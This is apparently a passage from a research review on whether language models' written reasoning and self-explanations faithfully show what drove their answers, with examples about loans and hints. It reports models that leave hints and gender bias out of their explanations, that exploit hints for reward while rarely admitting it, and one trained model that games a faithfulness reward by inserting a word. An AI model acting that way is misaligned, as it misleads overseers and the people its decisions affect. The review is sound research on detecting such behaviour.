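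*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by replacing that reasoning with an ellipsis. For 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this changed at most 20 percent of the answers. Substituting wrong reasoning changed more of them. On a task about spotting anachronisms, where reasoning had helped accuracy least, it changed over half of every model's answers. So a model may follow altered reasoning even when it doesn't need reasoning to reach its original answer. Neither experiment shows whether the original reasoning accurately described the model's grounds for its answer, since a model that settles on an answer early could still describe those grounds correctly.

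### Hints that go unmentioned

To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers usually add something to the prompt that could change its answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, so a complete explanation would mention the hint.

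In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When training by trial and error taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Young repeated the test on twelve newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model size explained little of the difference between models, but the kind of hint mattered a good deal.

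| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The judge matters a lot, since a second way of classifying the same texts raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare and don't reliably show a trend.

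Whether a reader sees the hint acknowledged also depends on which text they read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though some final answers may be too short to include it.

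In everyday use, the influence on a model's answer is more likely to be something the model has picked up about its user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political leaning. Each cue was either a plain summary or raw material like emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or through a software tool. Among the answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

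All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through a tool rather than a message. This second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Answers matched the preference only about half the time, so some matches were probably coincidence and the models had nothing to report. But coincidence would not easily explain why the gaps ran in the same direction for every model.

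### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Any short account of a large network omits a lot. They therefore measured how often *at least one* of several explanations mentions the hint. If *n* runs follow the hint and *c* of them mention it, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes a mention is

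faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With the professor's hint, one small Google model reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra runs hardly helped these three models.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But even if each run had only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about an 80 percent chance that at least one of 16 runs mentioned it. Repeated runs can therefore help an auditor, but they don't better inform an applicant who gets only one letter.

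Their other evidence concerns dependence. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning written without a hint. Let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the question with the hint and *c*<sub>h</sub> the reasoning written in response to it, which never mentions the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

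The indirect effect measures how the answers change when the model gets the reasoning produced with the hint but not the hint itself. With the professor's hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, so even reasoning that did not mention the hint helped to change the answers. That is evidence of causal faithfulness, but a reader of such reasoning sees an argument for the answer and cannot tell that a professor's supposed opinion prompted it.

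The model that the study used to check for mentions was also inaccurate. It found only 31 percent of them, and only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a separate network to split the activations of each of five models into features that stand for concepts. They found the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features from the direct run often greatly lowered the answer's probability, while removing random other features did almost nothing. The amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of this fall. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median fall only 54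 percent of the time. Some of the shared concepts that mattered most never appeared in the written reasoning, so omissions also occur when nobody has planted a hint.

### Mentioning what matters, and only that

A model could pass every hint test by repeating its whole input in each explanation. The measure that Siegel and colleagues call the *phi-CCT* (phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test) prevents this by also counting mentions of things that made no difference. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, run the model again, and record whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation contains the word. Over many insertions, let *a* be the number that changed the answer and got a mention, *b* the number that changed it without one, *c* the number that got a mention without changing it, and *d* the rest. The score is the correlation between changing the answer and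 being mentioned:

phi-CCT = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[ (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*) ].

In one example, a model is asked whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implies that he is outdoors. It first answers that the text doesn't settle this. When "greyish" is added before "building" in the text, a change no human reader would expect to matter, the model switches to yes with 94 percent probability. Its explanation cites the sweeping but doesn't mention "greyish".

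Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 5 of the others. Then

phi-CCT = (40 × 45 − 10 × 5) / √(50 × 50 × 45 × 55) ≈ 0.70.

If mentions are unrelated to impact, the expected score is zero. This makes the measure a more sensible training target than the share of influential words mentioned, which a model could maximise by copying the whole input into its explanation.

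The score also depends on how rare influential words are. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, and the explanations still mention 80 percent of the influential words and 10 percent of the rest. The score drops to 0.23, because the explanations now mention 99 words that didn't change the answer and only 8 that did. Influential words were nearly this rare on one dataset, where only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model. The model's concise explanations scored better there than its comprehensive ones. Siegel and colleagues therefore also propose a measure that uses the two mention rates separately, across explanations of several lengths.

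A test of 75 models with the phi-CCT found that larger ones within a family did better. The tasks were common-sense ones, however, where there is little for an accurate model's explanation to conceal. The measure also ignores how an explanation uses a word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced the version that the phi-CCT simplifies, acknowledges that illogical explanations can score well if they contain the right words, and that synonyms may go uncounted.

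### Contradicting the explanation

Sometimes an explanation rests on a fact that isn't in the input at all, so there is nothing to delete. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, add the *opposite* of the explanation to the question instead. If *E* is the explanation and ¬*E* its opposite, the score is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with ¬*E* added),

where *f* gives the probability of the original answer. An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), has an example about magnets. Asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, a model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the question begins by stating that similar poles *pull* each other closer, the model answers yes, so the explanation counts as faithful.

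Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this score is a sound estimate of faithfulness, but the example makes that hard to accept fully. The added sentence nearly states the new answer, so a model that follows its prompt would say yes regardless of how it had reached the original no, even if it had memorised the answer to that exact question. The test does show that the explanation is relevant and that the model will act on a statement that contradicts it. Models also followed wrong reasoning in the anachronism task, even though they had hardly needed their own reasoning there.

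The method then searches for higher-scoring explanations by showing an explanation-writing model its previous attempts and their scores and asking for a better one. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 wrote explanations of answers from two much smaller models, and within 20 rounds the scores rose well above those of ordinary self-explanations. Because the search rewards explanations whose reversal changes the answer, it may favour decisive facts over the ones the model used.

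### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests also become less informative as models stop falling for the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, which is another language model, sees a question and the answer that the first model gave. It then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is its accuracy without the explanation and *A*<sub>1</sub> its accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

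(*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>).

The gain is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove. For example, if the observer's accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the observer less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five observers. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The altered questions came from the datasets themselves and differed from the originals in at most two features, such as a patient's age or type of chest pain, so they described realistic cases.

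Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Among the small open-weight models, the larger ones did better, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The average gain was 43 percent for questions about diabetes and only 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict whatever explanation it gives. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach a gain of 78 percent for one Qwen model and 91 percent for one Gemma model. The actual gains for these models were about 35 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

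Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Family explained | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
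| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded gains.) In every family, a model's own explanations were better than those from an outside model, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outside explanations still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, which suggests that most of it comes from general knowledge about how a language model would approach such questions.

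Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was around 15 percent for the smallest models and 7 percent for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, but the second contradicts the principle GPT-5.2 gave for the first. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

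This pattern was not typical. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the altered question changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex or race. Most of the errors therefore looked more like trouble describing a complicated judgement than like hiding a bias.

### Whether better prediction is enough

Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because a model writes them without access to a record of how it reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues call their results a positive case for faithfulness. They can both be right about the same model. Suppose the bank's language model approves everyone with steady income except people from one postcode, and its explanations only ever mention income. An observer predicts 70 percent of its decisions correctly without the explanations and 95 percent with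 them, missing only the 5 percent of applicants who have steady income and live in that postcode. The gain is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, far above anything Mayne and colleagues measured. But a test that changed only the postcode would show that the explanations never mention it, even when it changes the decision.

Correct predictions on altered inputs are the right kind of evidence for claims about behaviour. But the gain in accuracy measures what an observer learns from an explanation, which can differ from the explanation's literal content. If nearly everyone with collateral also has a guarantor, a false explanation that cites collateral will improve predictions of a model whose decisions depend only on guarantors. A true explanation produces no gain if the observer would have guessed it anyway.

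Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, raises a similar problem about using language models to explain human decisions. A system could predict a person's choice and attach a persuasive reason to it without identifying why the person made it. Wang would credit such a system with explanation only if the evidence rules out this possibility. By that standard, the small advantage of a model's own explanations over outside ones is better evidence of self-knowledge than the whole gain from its own explanations, because both sets of explanations justify the same answers.

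Even a real gain is an average, so the model's explanations would score well while misinforming every applicant it refused because of their postcode. A regulator could expose this by changing the postcode on real applications, but would first have to suspect that the postcode mattered.

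## Tying verbal explanations to computed quantities

A regulator can change the postcode on a loan application and measure whether the decision changes. Several recent systems take measurements like this before anyone reads the explanation, then make the explanation and the results agree. Some do the calculation outside the language model and put the result into words. Others train the model to report measured facts about itself, or change its decision to fit its explanation. They all rely on the argument that an explanation is faithful if it matches a precisely defined quantity.

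### Asking the model for the numbers

The simplest option would be to ask the language model for the quantity directly. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tried this with three models. Each model saw two records, such as listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, and judged whether they described the same thing. In the same reply, it scored the importance of each field or word and proposed a change to the records that would reverse its answer. The prompts defined the scores but did not say how to calculate them. When the researchers asked the models how they got the scores, the models gave largely inconsistent accounts. A model can't rerun itself on altered records while writing a single reply, so the scores were probably guesses about what ought to matter.

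The scores were also inconsistent, as guesses would be. Changing the prompt style changed how a model ranked the fields. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the rankings averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B. A field's score was often almost unrelated to the average score of the words in it. When the models proposed changing individual words to reverse the answer, on average no more than 5 percent of those words were among the ones they had ranked most important.

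Methods that alter the records and rerun the model were significantly more reliable, but they need many runs for each explanation. Teofili and colleagues therefore built Ellmer, which asks the model for scores using three different prompts, keeps the features that rank highly most often, and alters only those. This gave explanations of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. However, Ellmer may never test a feature that the model doesn't name, such as an applicant's postcode, even if it affected the model's output.

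### Reasons from a solver

An explanation can avoid guesswork if the decision comes from a program whose rules are written down. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, describes such a system for satellites that photograph the Earth. Customers order images, and a solver picks the most valuable schedule that obeys rules about storage, timing and contact with ground stations. When an operator asks why the schedule leaves out an order, the system works as follows:

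1. It adds a rule that the order must be in the schedule, and runs the solver again.
2. If a schedule exists, it reports which other orders would have to go and how much value would be lost.
3. If no schedule exists, it applies the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons to the rules instead of to features, which leaves a minimal set of rules that together make the order impossible.
4. It translates the remaining rules into terms the operator knows, using a label such as "storage" or "downlink" (sending images to the ground) attached to each rule.

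Khan requires every claim in an explanation to be checkable against the solver's model, and sets three conditions:

- *Soundness:* the cited rules are in the model, together they make the order impossible, and each of them is necessary for this.
- *Minimality:* no smaller part of the cited set would make the order impossible.
- *Completeness:* the cited rules are jointly enough to account for the rejection.

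The conditions overlap because soundness, as defined here, includes the other two. They don't guarantee that the explanation covers every obstacle. For the applicant in row 8 of the loan table, "no steady income" is a minimal and sufficient reason for refusal. But if she finds a job, she moves to row 4 and the bank still refuses her, because she has neither collateral nor a guarantor. Similarly, when a satellite order faces two separate conflicts, the algorithm returns only one.

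This did not happen in the one scenario that Khan used to test correctness. It had three satellites, ten orders and a single ground station on Svalbard, which two of the satellites could never contact. The third could, but it had only 1.6 GB of free storage and each image needed 1.8 GB. Seven orders were impossible. Their explanations cited 15 rules, all of which passed the soundness checks, and relaxing the cited kinds of rule made all seven orders possible. Eight runs with different random seeds gave the same explanations.

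For comparison, Khan wrote a program that inspects the finished schedule and reports the obstacles to each order's most promising opportunity. For two of the seven orders, it cited an obstacle that wasn't decisive. An operator who acted on such a mistake might pay for ground-station time that wouldn't help. For the three orders blocked by storage on one type of satellite and by missing contact on the other, it reported only the missing contact. Khan accepts that checking every opportunity would avoid some of these errors.

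The explanations for the test scenario took less than half a second in total, but with 200 orders they took 14 minutes. Khan has not yet tested the explanations on operators. More importantly, the method needs a list of rules to delete from, and a language model that decides on loans has no such list.

### Translating the explanation back

The satellite system uses fixed labels to turn the result into words. If a language model wrote the explanation instead, it could add a false claim. Khan forbids such claims but doesn't describe how to detect them. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, check the words by translating them back.

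Here the certificate is the thing to explain. A program checks whether a bank's workflow has some property, such as whether a payment can ever go out before sanctions screening, and it records the proof as a structured list of steps. One small network turns this certificate *C* into English. A second network sees only the English and rebuilds a certificate *C*′. An ordinary program then extracts the sets of facts *F*(*C*) and *F*(*C*′) and compares them:

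soundness = | *F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C*′) | / | *F*(*C*′) |

coverage = | *F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C*′) | / | *F*(*C*) |

Suppose the certificate contains three steps and the rebuilt version has two of them and nothing else. Soundness is 1 and coverage is 2/3. If the rebuilt version also has a step that isn't in the certificate, soundness falls to 2/3. An explanation passes only if its soundness is exactly 1, so it can omit steps and still pass. The researchers treat completeness as an editorial choice, because a full list of steps can be harder to follow.

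On 420 test certificates, the best single method of generating text had a pass rate of 61.7 percent. The researchers raised this to 90.0 percent by generating text with 37 methods and selecting among the results. For some types of certificate, they always used the method that had worked best in earlier tests, and for the rest they chose the text whose rebuilt certificate had the highest coverage. They also tested four commercial language models in all 16 pairings of writer and rebuilder, and the best pair reached 76.1 percent.

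The comparison favours the small networks, because the language models got only one attempt per certificate. The 90.0 percent is also hard to interpret, because the network that helped choose the texts also helped grade them. Rodriguez and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on faithfulness, since the second network fails on 3.6 percent of correct explanations. But that network could also rebuild the right certificate from a text that would mislead a person, and choosing among 37 texts makes any such errors more likely.

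The two networks might develop a private code, much as a selector and predictor can. To test this, the researchers altered the texts before the second network read them. Shuffling the words cut the pass rate from 61.7 to 6.2 percent, and swapping two step names cut it to 17.1 percent. The second network therefore uses the names and their order, but the test can't show that it understands each phrase as a compliance officer would. The commercial models' results give some reason to doubt that it does, since those models generally rebuilt certificates better from their own explanations than from another model's.

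Of the 42 texts that failed, 33 had only one wrong fact. The most common error was copying a step correctly but assigning it to the wrong part of the proof. A simple template would prevent such mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues object that every new type of certificate needs new templates, but they trained their own networks on text from 48 handwritten templates. A bank that needs only these 12 types could probably use the templates directly.

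### Training on measurements

When the model being explained is itself a language model, researchers can measure its behaviour and train it to report the results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* does this for three kinds of measurement:

- *Feature descriptions:* what kind of text activates a given internal feature, such as "city names".
- *Patching outcomes:* how the output changes when the researchers patch in an activation from a run on another sentence.
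- *Input removal:* how the answer to a multiple-choice question changes when a hint is removed.

The researchers also trained other models to explain the same target, to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right about both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Measurement | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | By itself, without training |
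|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training helped a lot, and each model explained itself better than the other model did. But the hint results may not show much insight into how a hint works. A model can report what it would answer without the hint just by ignoring the hint and answering the question, which naturally gives it an advantage over another model. The patching scores also depend less on the patched activation than one might expect. When the researchers hid the activation from Qwen3-8B during training, it still got 59.9 percent right from the sentence and the location of the patch.

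Similar models largely shared a model's advantage in describing its own features. A judge scored Llama 3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100. The similar Llama 3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers fitted a translation between the two models' activations. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-9B explained Gemma-2-9B better than Gemma-2-9B itself did. These results suggest that the quality of the descriptions depends most on how similarly the two models store information.

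Another automated system wrote the feature descriptions used as labels in training, and some of them were wrong. It described one feature as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", but the feature responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not". The trained model correctly called it a marker of comparisons or contrasts, and received the lowest possible score for disagreeing with the label. The researchers checked 100 of these lowest scores by hand. Bad labels accounted for more than 40, and only about 27 were clear mistakes by the trained model.

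Training also changes the model, while the measurements describe the model before training. The researchers accept this because they want to explain that earlier version. They warn that in high-stakes settings someone must still check the model's reports against experiments, so training saves work mainly where occasional mistakes are tolerable.

### Rewarding the right mentions

The trained models in those experiments answered questions about measurements, but a loan applicant needs an ordinary explanation that mentions the right facts without prompting. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, directly trained models to give such explanations. They inserted a phrase into a question and recorded whether it changed the model's answer. The model then wrote an explanation and received a reward of 1 if the explanation mentioned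 a phrase that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

The phrases were random words, such as "smilingly", or opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". Half of them had changed the answer, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning the phrase. The table gives the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether a phrase changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it.

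| Phrase | Model | Before training | After training | After training, on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Random word | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

The method works on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the 0.691 result applies only to one model and to opinions, which follow a few fixed patterns. With random words, almost nothing carried over to unseen tasks.

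Training on one kind of phrase hardly helped with the other. Cheah and colleagues report a small transfer for Llama, with a correlation of 0.178, and take it as a hint that the model learned a general rule about disclosure. In the text, they attribute this figure to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, but their results table lists it for the reverse direction and gives 0.057 for the one they discuss. Either way, a lender could not assume that a model trained to disclose a teacher's opinion would also disclose the influence of a postcode.

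In a separate experiment, they trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their decision. After training, Qwen3-8B's answers correlated with the truth at 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. But when these models had to explain a decision, they didn't mention the phrases, and often claimed that the word had made no difference. A model that can detect an influence when asked therefore won't necessarily mention it in an explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* similarly found that training on pairs of better and worse explanations, ranked using attributions, brought explanations closer to the attributions, while ordinary training on the same data had much less effect.

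The rewards, like the measurements in the previous experiments, came from the model as it was before training. Cheah and colleagues point out that a phrase that changed the old model's answer may not change the trained model's. They give conflicting accounts of whether the final scores used the old model's decisions or the trained model's. If the scores used the old model's decisions, the trained model may be accurately describing the old model rather than itself. They plan to remeasure influence at each step of training, which would fix this but require many more runs.

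### Making the decision fit the explanation

A false explanation can also become true if the decision changes to match it. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders it switched to the other candidate, who was now the woman. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, would not ask the model to admit the bias. Their "removal wrapper" stops gender from affecting the decision:

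1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the facts in the question and marks those that the explanation credits.
3. The second model deletes all the other facts.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

This method needs no access to the model's weights, and nobody has to suspect in advance that gender matters. If the loan model's explanations mention only income, the wrapper deletes the postcode, and the decision can't depend on it unless some remaining fact reveals it.

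Luo and colleagues compared how much each fact affected the answers with how often the explanations credited it. On questions with a hint that had previously changed the answer, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. On questions designed to elicit social bias, it rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped for every model.

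Qwen3.5-9B often credited different facts on different runs, which helps to explain the poor result. The wrapper guarantees that no uncredited fact affects the answer only if the second model makes no mistakes and the final explanation credits the same facts as the first. When the credited facts changed, a fact that survived the deletion could influence the new answer without appearing in the new explanation. The wrapper also doesn't prevent explanations from crediting facts that had no influence. Luo and colleagues reduced these errors in the larger Qwen3.5-27B by combining the wrapper with a method that splits each question into parts.

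The more serious risk is that the wrapper will turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Suppose a language model applies the loan rule correctly but explains the approval in row 1 by citing only the applicant's steady income. The wrapper then deletes her collateral and her guarantor. With only her income left in the input, as in row 4, the model may refuse her for lacking collateral that she actually has. Luo and colleagues reason that uncredited influences are often facts that shouldn't matter. That is plausible for hints and gender, but it is a much less safe assumption when a model omits a fact just to keep its explanation short.

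Other methods leave the model's decision unchanged and influence how it writes the explanation. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) first computes an attribution score for each input word, then increases the model's attention to the highest-scoring words while it writes its explanation. This requires access to the model's internals but no training, and it significantly improved faithfulness in tests with counterfactuals. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues) also extracts the important parts of the input first, then feeds them into the part of the system that writes the explanation. Both methods can make an explanation mention the right words, but they have less control over whether its statements about those words are correct. For example, an explanation that mentions the guarantor might still wrongly state that the applicant needed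 one.

### Whether matching words are enough

The shared argument is correct if "match" means that a sentence accurately states the result of the calculation. But a bank could meet that standard by writing, "Your income accounted for two thirds of your approval, and your guarantor for one sixth." These are the right Shapley values for the applicant in row 1 when the bank compares her with someone who has nothing, but other baselines would give other shares. Checking the words against the calculation cannot show which baseline she needed, so someone has to choose it based on what she wants to know.

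She is also likely to read "one sixth" in the letter as a small contribution that she could do without, which is true only while she has collateral. It would be better to choose a quantity that a plain sentence already expresses. She can understand "We would have refused you without a steady income" as written, and anyone with access to the model can test it.

An experimenter can sometimes test a language model's explanation by changing the input it cites. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B had to pick the film whose director died later. Its explanation for rejecting one film was that the profile did not mention the director's death. The experimenter can add a date of death to the profile and ask again. If the choice stays the same, the missing date wasn't the only obstacle, though it could still have been one of several, like the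 missing income in row 8. If the choice changes, the added date mattered, although perhaps partly because it drew attention to that film.

Readers may not rely on a verbal explanation alone. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants deciding whether to accept a model's verdict relied mainly on the evidence behind it and used the explanations as a supplement. The two kinds of explanation were about equally useful, perhaps because the evidence made up for their shortcomings. A bank could similarly show the applicant both the sentence about her income and the altered application that it refused. She would then at least know which comparison the sentence describes.

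Training raises a different worry, because a model may learn to pass the test without learning to explain. One question used by Cheah and colleagues asked what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into one of the options changed Llama's answer. After training, Llama explained that Remy would continue without worrying whether the directions were "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word, but it didn't tell the reader that the word had changed the answer. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying large parts of the question to earn rewards, but a model can earn the full reward by including just the inserted word.

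The wrapper gets a perfect score for admitting hints only because it deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't credit, so a measure that the method wasn't designed to satisfy would give more convincing evidence. Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether the explanations helped another model predict answers to related questions. On the questions with hints, the original explanations made those predictions worse, with gains of −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.19 for Gemma. With the wrapper, the gains were 0.21 and 0.13, though both estimates were very uncertain. On the social-bias questions, the wrapper alone changed the gain by no more than about 0.03 for any of the three models.
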